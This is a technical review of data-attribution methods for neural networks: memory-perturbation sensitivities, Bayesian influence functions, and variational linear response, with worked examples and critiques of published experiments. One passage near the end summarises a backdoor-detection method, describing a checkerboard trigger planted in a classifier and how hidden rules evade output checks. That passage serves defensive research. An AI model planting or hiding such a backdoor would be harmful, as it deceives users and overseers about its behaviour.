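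Koh and Liang smoothed the hinge loss by hand to make their estimates work, but here the width of Q sets the amount of smoothing. Nickl and colleagues consider this more principled, though none of their experiments uses a non-smooth loss like the hinge. They also suggest handling binary parameters through their probabilities, as in the coin example.

### Matching the measure to the optimiser

Many optimisers follow from the Bayesian learning rule under particular approximations to the precision of Q. Making the same approximations in the MPE gives a sensitivity measure for each optimiser. Each measure is the step the optimiser would take on the removed example alone, with the sign reversed and the learning rate left out.

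| Optimiser | What it divides the gradient by | Sensitivity to example i |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Nothing | ∇ℓᵢ |
| RMSprop and Adam | √s, where s is a running average of squared batch gradients | ∇ℓᵢ/√s |
| Newton's method | The Hessian H from the previous step | H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ |
| Online Newton | A running average S of Hessians | S⁻¹∇ℓᵢ |
| iBLR | A running average s of curvature estimates, one per parameter | ∇ℓᵢ/s, at the mean or a draw from Q |

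IVON is a version of iBLR, so it has the same sensitivity measure. The choice of measure can change which examples look important. In the earlier case, the loss had a curvature of 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Example A had a gradient of 10 along the first parameter, and example B had a gradient of 1 along the second. The SGD measure gives A ten times the sensitivity of B, while Newton's measure gives B ten times the sensitivity of A. If the average squared gradients are also 100 and 1, Adam's measure gives A and B the same sensitivity.

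Nickl and colleagues argue that a sensitivity measure should use the optimiser's own divisor S, or preconditioner, because that is the optimiser's estimate of the posterior precision. SGD doesn't estimate the Hessian, so an estimate has to be added afterwards, and it may be poorly conditioned and give fragile results. By the same argument, TracIn could be adapted to optimisers other than SGD by putting S⁻¹ between the two gradients in each dot product.

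But the sensitivity measure that matches an optimizer isn't necessarily accurate. If a loss has a single minimum, SGD, Adam and Newton's method all eventually reach it. Removing a training example then moves the minimum by the same amount for all three, but only Newton's measure approximates that change.

Another weakness of Adam's preconditioner is that it depends on batch size, because it squares the average gradient of a batch. If single-example gradients are independent and average zero, the squared average is four times smaller with batches of 32 than with batches of 8. The preconditioner then halves, although the curvature of the loss is the same.

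### A leave-one-out loss without retraining

For standard classification losses, the gradient of the loss is ∇ℓᵢ = eᵢ∇fᵢ, where fᵢ is the network's raw output on the example and eᵢ is its prediction error, the predicted probability minus the label. Treating the output as linear in the parameters, the change in the output when example i is removed is

∇fᵢᵀS⁻¹∇fᵢ eᵢ = vᵢeᵢ.

Under the same linear approximation, vᵢ is the variance of the output over networks drawn from Q. This extends the earlier regression result to networks. The change in probability is the change in raw output multiplied by the slope of the function that turns raw outputs into probabilities.

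The loss on each example at its shifted output, fᵢ + vᵢeᵢ, estimates how well the network would do on the example if it had not been trained on it. Averaging this over the training set estimates the leave-one-out loss, which should be close to the loss on new data. Suppose a binary classifier has an output variance of 0.5 on two training images:

| Image | Probability of its label | Error | Change in output | Training loss | Estimated loss without it |
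|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Possibly mislabelled | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.45 | 2.303 | 2.716 |

The loss rises by 0.005 for the first image and by 0.41 for the second. These increases are close to vᵢeᵢ², so scaling every variance by the same factor scales the gap between the estimated and training losses by roughly that factor.

iBLR and IVON produce the variances S⁻¹ as a by-product of training. Computing the sensitivity estimate still requires a pass over the training examples to differentiate the model's output on each one.

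### Comparisons with retraining

Nickl and colleagues tested the MPE on small image classifiers, and Shen and colleagues tested it on larger ones trained with IVON. The experiments that compare sensitivities with retraining all use K-FAC to compute the curvature after ordinary training. The experiments with learned variances compare the result only with test loss.

| Experiment | Networks and data | Source of the variances | Compared with |
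|---|---|---|---|
| Removing single images | Perceptron on MNIST, LeNet5 on FashionMNIST, convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | K-FAC | Warm-start retraining |
| Removing groups | Perceptrons on two USPS digits and on MNIST | K-FAC | Warm-start retraining |
| Removing whole classes | Perceptrons and LeNet5 on MNIST and FashionMNIST | K-FAC | Test loss after warm-start retraining |
| Choosing the weight penalty | As for single images | K-FAC | Test loss |
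| Following the test loss during training | Five combinations of network and data, up to ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | iBLR | Test loss |
| The same, on larger networks | ResNet-18 and PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | IVON | Test loss |

For the first experiment, Nickl and colleagues removed 1,000 random images one at a time from MNIST, 1,000 from FashionMNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10. After each removal they trained for another 200 to 300 epochs from the existing parameters, at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than before. They measured how much the predicted probabilities for the removed image changed. The estimates ranked the images in roughly the same order as the measured changes. Most images had very little effect, and those with the largest effects were often ambiguous or possibly mislabelled.

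This is easier than estimating the effect on another query, because an example usually affects its own prediction most. The prediction error alone may also account for much of the agreement. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks classified 99.9% of their training images correctly, and removing an image that a network already fits almost perfectly changes little when retraining starts from the trained weights. Without a comparison to ranking by error alone, we can't tell how much the variance added.

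The group experiment removed 16 images at a time from a set of handwritten 3s and 5s, and 64 at a time from MNIST. The estimates again correlated well with the results of retraining. On the 3s and 5s, they did so even with a shortcut that ignores how removing one member of the group affects the prediction for another.

The estimate for removing a whole class used a much cruder approximation, replacing the summed gradient of the class with the gradient of a single image, so it can't be expected to give the right size of the effect. Still, on FashionMNIST it correlated well with the test loss of networks retrained without the class. Shirts and pullovers had the largest effect, and bags and trousers the smallest. But there are only ten classes, and a simpler score, such as the training loss on each class, might have given a similar order.

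All of these networks used a penalty on large weights and a warm start, and influence estimates tend to do relatively well under those conditions. Since the variances came from K-FAC, the experiments mainly support the standard influence formula and provide little evidence about variances learned during training.

### Predicting the test loss

The leave-one-out estimate could help choose a network's settings without setting aside validation data. Nickl and colleagues trained networks from scratch with different strengths of the weight penalty, 96 each for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10. The estimate, again from K-FAC, almost perfectly matched the test loss on each dataset after they smoothed the curves with a short moving average. They did not compute the true leave-one-out loss, which would have required retraining without each image in turn.

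They next computed the estimate repeatedly during training, using variances learned by iBLR. It followed the test loss well for two networks on MNIST, one on FashionMNIST and two on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained all of these networks except ResNet-20 with SGD and computed the estimate from two approximations of the Gauss-Newton curvature. The diagonal approximation worked poorly. K-FAC was better but still worse than iBLR, even though iBLR, like the diagonal approximation, keeps only one curvature value per parameter. Both SGD estimates also required an extra pass over the data and careful damping.

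The comparison favours iBLR because its scale was tuned to the result. Like IVON, iBLR has a starting constant h₀, which affects the size of the learned variances and therefore the estimated gap between training and test loss. Nickl and colleagues tried four values of h₀, from 0.01 to 0.5, and chose one that predicted generalisation well. Choosing h₀ this way requires some measure of test performance, although they describe the method as predicting test performance from training data alone. The estimate still had to match the shape of the curve with only one constant tuned, which is some evidence that iBLR's variances are useful.

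The two optimisers also produced different networks. On CIFAR-10, the smaller convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 81.0% with iBLR, but 75.4% and 73.6% in the two SGD runs. Part of the difference in the estimates may therefore come from the networks rather than the curvature.

The K-FAC estimate became less accurate when a network began to overfit, though Nickl and colleagues suggest that it can still serve as a warning of overfitting. Results were mixed with Adam's own measure. The gap between the estimate and the test loss was generally smaller with batches of 8 than with batches of 32, which fits the idea that squaring a large batch's average gradient estimates the curvature poorly.

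### Larger networks trained with IVON

Shen and colleagues applied the same estimate to a ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters, trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. With IVON's variances, the estimate closely followed the test loss throughout training. With variances computed from Adam's running averages, the estimate fell close to zero and reflected the training loss more than the test loss. On CIFAR-10, IVON's estimate was also closer to the test loss than the AdamW and SGD estimates were, for both ResNet-18 and the much deeper PreResNet-110.

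They also chose h₀ partly to make the estimate accurate, while keeping test accuracy competitive. On CIFAR-10 they used h₀ = 0.1, and the mean parameters reached accuracies of 93.7% and 93.5%. With h₀ = 0.5, which they had used to compare optimisers, the accuracies were 94.2% and 94.0%, so the better loss estimate came with slightly lower accuracy.

Neither SGD nor AdamW got a comparable adjustment. For SGD, Shen and colleagues set every variance to about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. IVON's variances started at about 10/n on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they started at 124/n, while the formula for AdamW gives at most 10/n if its constant is the optimiser's weight decay of 0.1. A larger variance gives a larger estimated gap, so some of IVON's advantage may come from its scale. Multiplying the SGD and AdamW variances by a constant chosen in the same way would make the comparison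 fairer.

It's also unclear how much of IVON's variance on ImageNet was learned. With β₂ = 0.999999, h₀ still made up at least 37% of the curvature average at the end of training if the batches had 128 images or more. On CIFAR-10, with β₂ = 0.99999 and batches of 50, h₀'s share fell to about 14% after 200 epochs. The CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore a better test of the learned variances, though they use smaller networks.

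Even a perfect match with the test loss wouldn't show that individual sensitivities are correct. Suppose removing two examples would raise their losses by 0.1 and 0.3. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.1 would have the right average but rank the examples in the wrong order. Checking the order would require removing examples and retraining with IVON.

### How sensitivities change during training

Both groups also looked at which images had high sensitivities. With IVON, the ImageNet images of great white sharks with low sensitivity were mostly typical, while those with high sensitivity were unusual. In one, a woman's face was more prominent than the shark. This would be expected because sensitivity is a product of error and variance, but an unusual image need not have a large effect on retraining.

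On FashionMNIST, Nickl and colleagues found that LeNet5 became increasingly sensitive to a small fraction of the images as training progressed. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues describe the distribution of sensitivities as flattening between epochs 50 and 100, as the network became highly sensitive to more images. They suggest that the network learns such images later. The two results could differ because of the dataset or the stage of training. Neither group used retraining to check whether the true effects changed in the same way.

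The ImageNet experiment appears to be the largest published test of the MPE. Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with IVON, but they report sensitivities only for image classifiers. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks influence through the training of Pythia language models, after checking against leave-one-out retraining in a toy model, but it uses the Bayesian influence function rather than the MPE. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* tests that function with the LDS and compares it with EK-FAC.

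## Influence as a covariance under the posterior

The memory-perturbation equation requires a fitted Gaussian and the gradient for each training example. With samples from the posterior, we can instead estimate an example's influence from losses alone, because the influence is the negative of a covariance under the posterior.

### The identity

As before, give example z an extra weight ε. The posterior is now proportional to the prior P(θ) times e^(−L(θ) − εℓ(z, θ)). For any quantity q(θ), such as a query's loss, the posterior expectation is N/Z, where

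N = ∫ q(θ) e^(−L − εℓ) P(θ) dθ and Z = ∫ e^(−L − εℓ) P(θ) dθ.

Differentiating either integral with respect to ε multiplies its integrand by −ℓ. At ε = 0, N′/Z is therefore −E[qℓ] and Z′/Z is −E[ℓ], so the quotient rule gives

dE[q]/dε = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −E[qℓ] + E[q]E[ℓ] = −Cov(q, ℓ).

This derivative is the Bayesian influence function, or BIF. Giving an example more weight lowers the posterior probability of networks with a high loss on it. If those networks also tend to have a high loss on the query, the expected query loss falls, so the example is helpful.

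Suppose the posterior gives two networks, A and B, a probability of ½ each. Their losses on the example are 1 and 3, and their losses on the query are 0.5 and 0.7. The covariance is 0.1, so the influence is −0.1. We can check this by increasing the example's weight by 0.1. This multiplies the odds of B by e^(−0.2), lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.45, and the expected query loss falls from 0.6 to 0.59. The influence comes entirely from the shift in probability between the two networks, which the classical formula omits because it follows a single minimum.

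The derivation uses no gradient, Hessian or minimum, but it requires moving the derivative inside the integral. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017) justify this step in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* by assuming that fixed functions with finite integrals bound the reweighted densities.

The BIF can also detect effects that the classical formula misses in flat directions. In the two-parameter model with losses ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)² and ½(θ₁ − 2)², the second example has a classical influence of zero. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of θ₁ is 1, and the BIF of the second example on that variance is −1. (It is still only a derivative. Removing the example would make the variance infinite, while the linear estimate is 2.)

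### From priors to data weights

Statisticians first used the identity to study the choice of prior. In *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, Gustafson (1996) studied how fast a posterior expectation changes with the prior. If the prior is multiplied by e^(εu), where u is a function of the parameters, the expectation of q changes at a rate of Cov(q, u). The posterior depends only on the product of the prior and the likelihoods, so choosing u = ℓ has the same effect as lowering an example's weight by ε. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan list several other versions of the result, the earliest from 1986.

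Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, used the covariance formula to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary if the data had been a different random sample. One of their examples is a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election, where a different sample would mean that pollsters had interviewed different people. The standard method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and recomputes the posterior each time. Giordano and Broderick instead compute one covariance per observation from a single set of posterior samples, then estimate the variance of the posterior mean from how much these covariances differ. Their formula has a plus sign because it uses log-likelihoods, which are the negatives of the losses.

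For a fixed number of parameters, the variance estimate provably becomes correct as the dataset grows, and each covariance approaches the classical influence, computed from the gradient and the inverse Hessian. If the number of parameters grows with the data and many of them stay uncertain, the identity still holds, but the variance estimate is generally wrong even in the limit. Neural networks may well be closer to this second case.

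Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, collects the posterior covariances between the log-likelihoods of every pair of examples into an n by n matrix W. Each entry is minus the influence of one example on another's expected loss. The diagonal entries are variances, so to first order, extra weight on an example cannot increase its own expected loss. A few eigenvectors often account for most of W. In that case, a few weighted combinations of examples are enough to approximate how any posterior expectation responds to changes in the examples' weights, and Iba bounds the error by the size of the omitted eigenvalues.

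### The three-point regression again

With noise of variance 1 and a flat prior, the slope θ for the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 5) has a Gaussian posterior with mean 1.429 and variance 1/14. If δ is the difference between θ and its mean, the losses on the first and third points are

ℓ₁ = 0.092 + 0.429δ + 0.5δ²

ℓ₃ = 0.255 − 2.143δ + 4.5δ².

Because the posterior is symmetric, δ and δ² are uncorrelated. The influence of the third point on the mean slope is therefore −Cov(ℓ₃, θ) = 2.143/14 = 0.153, as in the classical formula.

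For its influence on the first point's expected loss, the linear terms contribute 2.143 × 0.429/14 = 0.066, which is the classical influence. The squared terms contribute −0.5 × 4.5 × 2/196 = −0.023, where 2/196 is the variance of δ². The BIF is therefore 0.043.

The extra term reflects a change in the posterior's width. If the slope has mean m and variance v, the expected loss on the first point is ½(m − 1)² + ½v. Extra weight on the third point moves m further from 1, which raises this loss, but also shrinks v, which lowers the loss. The classical formula includes only the change in m.

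| Quantity | Influence of the third point | Linear estimate for removal | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | 0.153 | −0.153 | −0.429 |
| Loss on the first point at the mean slope | 0.066 | −0.066 | −0.092 |
| Expected loss on the first point | 0.043 | −0.043 | −0.028 |

Linear estimates are still inaccurate for removing observations when they use the posterior. Iba also gives the second derivative, which is the posterior average of a product of three deviations from the mean, one for the quantity and one for each of the two observations whose weights change. Including it improves the estimated change in slope from −0.153 to −0.251, still well short of the actual change of −0.429.

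With more data, the difference between the BIF and the classical formula shrinks. If each point appeared a hundred times, the squared terms would reduce the influence of one copy by 0.35% instead of 35%.

### The local Bayesian influence function

Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is infeasible, and researchers usually want to study one trained network anyway. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, Kreer, Wu and colleagues therefore sample only near the trained parameters θ*. They replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, so the density of the local posterior is proportional to

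e^(−L(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²).

The constant γ sets the strength of this tether. When the loss is bowl-shaped, the tether adds γ to the curvature in every direction, so the leading term of the local BIF is the classical influence with damping γ.

To draw samples, Kreer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a random walk guided by the loss:

1. Start at θ*.
2. Record the current loss on every training example to be scored and on every query. This requires only forward passes.
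3. Compute the gradient on a random batch, scale it up to the full dataset, add γ(θ − θ*), and move against the result by ε/2 times its size, where ε is now the step size.
4. Add random noise with variance ε to each parameter and return to step 2.

A long enough walk with small steps visits parameters roughly in proportion to their probability under the local posterior. In the regression, with ε = 0.01 and no tether, each step moves the slope 7% of the way back to 1.429 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

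The recorded losses for each example form its loss trace. Here are short traces for four invented draws in the regression:

| Slope θ | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first point | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.320 |
| Loss on the third point | 1.445 | 0.605 | 0.125 | 0.080 |

One loss rises as the other falls, so the third point is harmful to the first. The sample covariance is −0.068, so the estimated influence is 0.068. The true value is 0.043, and more draws would bring the estimate closer to it. Kreer and colleagues used 400 draws from four walks for a small image classifier, and 5,000 from five walks for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also multiplied the data term by a constant, which they tuned along with γ and ε.

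### Influence between tokens

A language model's loss on a passage is the sum of its losses on the tokens. The covariance between two sums is the sum of the covariances between their terms, so the influence of one passage on another is exactly the sum of the influences between pairs of tokens, one from each passage. The traces for two passages of 150 tokens give more than 22,000 of these scores without more forward passes. With EK-FAC, the usual per-token score is the influence of a training token on the whole query, and splitting the query as well would need a separate calculation for each query token.

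A high covariance may only mean that one of the losses varies a lot. In the regression, the loss on the second point is always four times the loss on the first, so the third point has four times as much influence on the second as on the first (0.171 against 0.043). Kreer and colleagues often normalise the scores by dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. The loss on the third point has a correlation of −0.47 with each of the other two losses. Correlations are easier to compare, but they no longer estimate how much a loss would change.

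In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, "She" correlated strongly with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". Scores for whole passages were less informative. For a query in which an assistant describes its objective function, neither the BIF's nor EK-FAC's top-ranked passages were easy to interpret, and the BIF's mostly shared common words or punctuation with the query.

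### Comparisons with retrained networks

Kreer and colleagues tested the local BIF on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They used all 10,000 test images as queries, retrained 100 networks on random subsets of the training data, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. They varied both the number of training images they scored and the fraction of those images in each subset.

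The local BIF and EK-FAC had about the same LDS. The BIF was slightly ahead when there were few images to score and slightly behind when there were many. Both consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity, although TRAK was run on only one trained network and normally averages over several. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

The LDS varied considerably from seed to seed, while the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity gave similar results within each seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence methods in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Their set-up may also have contributed, because the network that supplied the scores trained for eight epochs but the retrained networks trained for only one, and an example's influence may well change in between.

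Their formula for the LDS also differs from the usual one. It ranks the queries by loss within each subset and averages over subsets, whereas Park and colleagues rank the subsets for each query. If the experiments follow the formula as written, a method can score well by separating hard test images from easy ones, and its scores aren't comparable with the LDS figures in other papers.

The abstract calls the results state of the art, but the comparison did not include ASTRA, which scored much higher than EK-FAC when Wang and colleagues tested both on the same kind of network.

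The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned 100 more models on random halves of those sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Even with the best sampler settings found in a wide search, the BIF scores well below gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. Another possible cause is that fine-tuning changed every parameter but the random walk varied only the attention weights, so the BIF couldn't measure influence through the other layers.

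### Cost on larger language models

The local BIF doesn't require fitting curvature matrices, which matters more for large models. Kreer and colleagues timed it against EK-FAC on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, scoring 400 training sequences for 18 queries. On the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC's fitted matrices for the 2.8-billion-parameter model took up 41 gigabytes on disk.

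They did no retraining at this scale, so the comparison shows only how long each method takes to produce scores. It also favours the BIF, because there were few sequences to score and EK-FAC first had to fit its matrices to a million passages. EK-FAC also ran in a memory-saving mode that moved some of the work to slower processors. The BIF used 2,000 draws, so each additional training sequence needs 2,000 forward passes, and a million sequences would need two billion. After the fit, EK-FAC needs only one gradient per training sequence and can reuse it for a batch of queries. The BIF is therefore best suited to small sets of candidate examples, or to scores for individual tokens.

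The two methods can also differ on whether an example helps. On Inception-v1, an ImageNet classifier, both ranked the same training image first for three of the four queries shown. But for a picture of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, since oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another, but they didn't test this by retraining.

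### Influence at different stages of training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* develops this idea for networks that learn broad categories before narrow ones. Suppose networks A and B from the first example represent two stages of learning. When each has a probability of ½, the shift between them contributes 0.1 to the covariance of the two losses. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it contributes only 0.036. An example's influence can therefore peak, or even change sign, as a network moves from one stage to the next. (The tether may keep the samples near one stage, in which case they would miss this contribution.)

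In a small linear network that learned about animals and plants, training on a dog at first lowered the loss on a sparrow, because both are animals, but later raised it as the network learned to distinguish mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern over time. In another test, leaving out an example for only a short part of training had the greatest effect when that part included the peak in the example's influence. This result supports the BIF more directly than a resemblance between curves does, but only in a toy model. In larger language models, the influence of tokens such as delimiters changed abruptly around known stages of development.

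### Detecting anomalous inputs

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use loss traces to find inputs that a network handles unusually. For example, an attacker may have trained an image classifier to answer "airplane" whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. The classifier gives the same answer for a real airplane, so checking the answer alone may not reveal this hidden rule, or backdoor.

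One backdoor detection method samples parameters near the trained network and records the losses on a small set of trusted inputs and on the new input, using the network's own answer as the label. It flags the new input if its loss has a low correlation with the trusted losses. A backdoor must leave normal predictions intact, so it should depend mostly on parameter directions in which the loss on normal data is flat. Moving the parameters along those directions changes the loss on a backdoored input but hardly affects the trusted losses.

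On a benchmark of seven attacks and four image datasets, the method had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. On language models, for several kinds of backdoor, it ranked a random backdoored input as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 98% of the time. It also worked on models whose internal activations had been disguised to defeat other detectors. These results show that the correlations contain useful information about a network. However, the task doesn't involve removing training data, so the results aren't evidence that BIF scores predict the effects of retraining.

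### Using samples from a variational posterior

The local BIF takes its samples from a random walk that follows the loss, not from a fitted distribution such as a variational posterior. But the covariance calculation needs only parameter samples, and a distribution Q learned by IVON could supply them. One would draw networks from Q, record their losses on the training examples and queries, and compute the same covariances. The draws would be independent and require no gradients, and Q's variances would replace the tether. Kreer and colleagues did not try this.

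A covariance under the variational posterior Q gives the rate at which an expectation changes when we multiply Q by e^(−εℓ). Retraining with the extra weight would instead fit a new Q, and the resulting changes in the expectation are guaranteed to agree only if Q is the exact posterior.

The two-parameter model with losses ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)² and ½(θ₁ − 3)² has its minimum at (3, 1). Adding an example with loss ½(θ₁ − 5)² and a small weight ε increases θ₁, so θ₂ has to fall to keep their sum at 4. The best Gaussian with a separate variance for each parameter has variances of 0.5 and 1, but no covariance between θ₁ and θ₂.

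| Calculation | Influence on the mean of θ₁ | Influence on the mean of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance under the exact posterior | 2 | −2 |
| Fitting Q again | 2 | −2 |
| Covariance under Q | 1 | 0 |

Fitting Q again gives the right answer, but the covariance under Q gives half the correct influence on θ₁ and zero influence on θ₂. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2016), in *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes*, warn of the same problem when measuring sensitivity to the prior. They instead differentiate the fitted Q, which accounts for how all its means and variances would adjust. This requires solving a linear system in the parameters of Q. IVON learns two numbers per weight, so the system's matrix would have four times as many entries as the Hessian.

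For a Gaussian Q with a separate variance σ² for each parameter, the covariance between a loss and a parameter equals σ² times the average slope of the loss. The influence on that parameter's mean is therefore −σ²E_Q[ℓ′], which is the practical estimate from the memory-perturbation equation (MPE) with its sign reversed. Sampling losses gives the same answer for the means as the MPE, apart from the sign, and is noisier but needs no gradients. For a query's expected loss, the covariance also includes the effect of changes in Q's spread, such as the −0.023 in the regression.

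If the effective sample size κ is ten times the number of training examples n, the covariances under Q are roughly ten times too small. Multiplying them by κ/n corrects the scale, because κ also multiplies the effect of any extra weight on an example's loss. The correction is the same for every example, so it doesn't change their ranking.

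## How errors in the approximate posterior change the sensitivities

A wrong effective sample size multiplies all the covariances by roughly the same factor, so it mostly preserves the ranking of examples. An error in the shape of Q can change which examples look important. IVON learns a separate variance for each parameter and no covariances, so its Q can't represent a rise in one parameter compensating for a fall in another.

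### A diagonal Gaussian with two parameters

Suppose a model has parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and its outputs on three training examples are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₁ + θ₂. With noise of variance 1 and a flat prior, the posterior is Gaussian. Its precision matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its covariance matrix, the inverse, has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The data determine the sum of the parameters more precisely than their difference.

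Suppose we add a new example with a small weight, and its output is either θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − θ₂. The output gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the posterior variances of the outputs are 2/3 and 2. Sensitivity is the prediction error times this variance, so for equal errors it is three times as large when the output is θ₁ − θ₂.

The best Gaussian without covariances gives each parameter a variance of ½, which is one divided by that parameter's diagonal entry in the precision matrix. This is the variance θ₁ would have if θ₂ were fixed. Both outputs then have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, so the threefold difference disappears. More accurate variances wouldn't restore it, because any Gaussian without covariances gives both outputs the same variance.

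A full-covariance Gaussian would solve this problem, but it has far more parameters to learn. In *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, Giordano and colleagues report that the full-covariance option in their software estimated posterior means much less accurately than the diagonal option.

### Differentiating the fitted distribution

Here too, fitting Q again with the new example gives the right means, although a covariance computed from Q is wrong. We can find the derivative of the refitted means by applying the influence function to variational training itself. Let η stand for all the means and variances of Q, and let F(η) be the variational objective with κ = n. An example with weight ε adds εE_Q[ℓ] to F. The gradient with respect to η must stay at zero as ε grows, so the same steps as for an ordinary network give

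dη/dε = −(∇²F)⁻¹ ∇E_Q[ℓ].

Multiplying by the gradient of E_Q[q] with respect to η gives the influence on a query's expected loss. The formula requires a smooth objective and a strict local minimum. If Q shrinks to a single point, the formula becomes the ordinary influence function.

In the two-parameter model, the block of ∇²F for the means has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is the full precision matrix. Q has no covariances, but the expected loss still contains the product of the two means, so the objective has the same curvature in the means as the loss has in the parameters.

 

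| | Output θ₁ + θ₂ | Output θ₁ − θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance under the exact posterior | 2/3 | 2 |
| Variance under Q | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output when Q is fitted again, per unit of weight and error | 2/3 | 2 |

Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015), in *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes*, use such derivatives to correct the covariances of Q, a technique that physicists call linear response. Under the exact posterior, adding a small multiple of θ₂ to the log-density changes the mean of θ₁ at a rate equal to their covariance. If Q's means respond to such pushes as the exact means would, their rates of change give the true covariances. The corrected covariance matrix is

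(I − VH)⁻¹V,

where V is the covariance under Q and H describes how a change in one of Q's averages pulls on the others. For the two means in the example, V has ½ on its diagonal and H has −1 off its diagonal. A push of 1 on θ₁ first moves its mean by ½. This pulls the mean of θ₂ down by ¼, which in turn moves θ₁ up by another ⅛, and so on. The movements of θ₁ add up to 2/3 and those of θ₂ to −1/3, which are the correct variance and covariance.

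### Linear response on advertising data

Giordano and colleagues tested the correction on 61,895 clicks on ads. Their model predicted whether a click led to an action such as a purchase, using five numerical features and a separate effect for each of 5,000 advertisers. They compared the standard deviations from Q with those from a long run of posterior sampling.

| Parameter | Posterior sampling | Q | Q after linear response |
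|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the third feature | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Coefficient of the fifth feature | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Effect of one advertiser | 0.663 | 0.605 | 0.649 |
| Precision of the advertiser effects | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

Sensitivities depend on variances, which are the squares of these numbers. Q's variance is about 50 times too small for the fifth feature's coefficient, but only 17% too small for the advertiser's effect. Sensitivities computed from Q would therefore greatly understate the importance of examples that act through the coefficient, relative to examples that act through the advertiser's effect.

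The correction almost eliminates both errors but makes the last row worse. It relies on Q's averages responding correctly, which is more likely for means than for measures of spread. The sampling was also unreliable for two parameters not shown here, for which 5,000 draws had an effective sample size of only about 30.

Sampling took almost six hours. Fitting Q took 57 seconds, and the whole calculation, including the sensitivities, took about nine minutes, most of it spent building and solving a linear system for the 10,014 numbers that define Q. Conjugate gradients could compute the response for one parameter in about nine seconds, using 81 Hessian-vector products.

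If a network is trained with IVON, its final Q may also need extra optimisation before the derivatives are useful, because IVON draws new noise at every step. On other models, Giordano and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent usually stopped too far from the optimum for the derivatives to be useful. They instead fixed ten random draws, reused them throughout training, and minimised the resulting objective with a second-order method.

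Even an exact derivative can poorly predict the effect of a large change. In *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes*, Giordano and colleagues gradually replaced one prior with another that fitted simulated data much better. The posterior mean moved very quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope greatly overestimated the effect of replacing the prior completely.

### What the memory-perturbation equation leaves out

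The memory-perturbation equation (MPE) removes an example's contribution to Q and keeps the other examples' contributions fixed. If Q is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, an example with the quadratic loss ½θᵀAθ − bᵀθ contributes A to the precision and b to the precision times the mean. These contributions don't depend on Q, so the MPE is exact when every example's loss is quadratic.

For quadratic losses, the MPE is exact only if Q can represent the covariances that the data create. If Q has no covariances, the example's contribution to the product of the first parameter's precision and mean is b₁ − A₁₂m₂, which changes whenever the second mean, m₂, moves. In the two-parameter model, suppose an example with loss gradient (1, 1) or (1, −1) is given a small weight. Under the MPE, each mean moves by 1/2 per unit of weight for either gradient. When Q is refitted, each mean moves by 1/3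 per unit of weight for (1, 1) and by 1 for (1, −1).

When the losses aren't quadratic, the MPE can be wrong even with one parameter. At the best Gaussian, the expected slope of the total loss is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

E_Q[L″](dm/dε) + ½E_Q[L‴](dv/dε) = −E_Q[ℓ′],

where m and v are the mean and variance of Q. The MPE leaves out the term with the third derivative, L‴. If the loss is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, narrowing Q changes the average slope of the existing examples, and the mean has to move to compensate. (The corresponding equation for v also contains a fourth derivative.)

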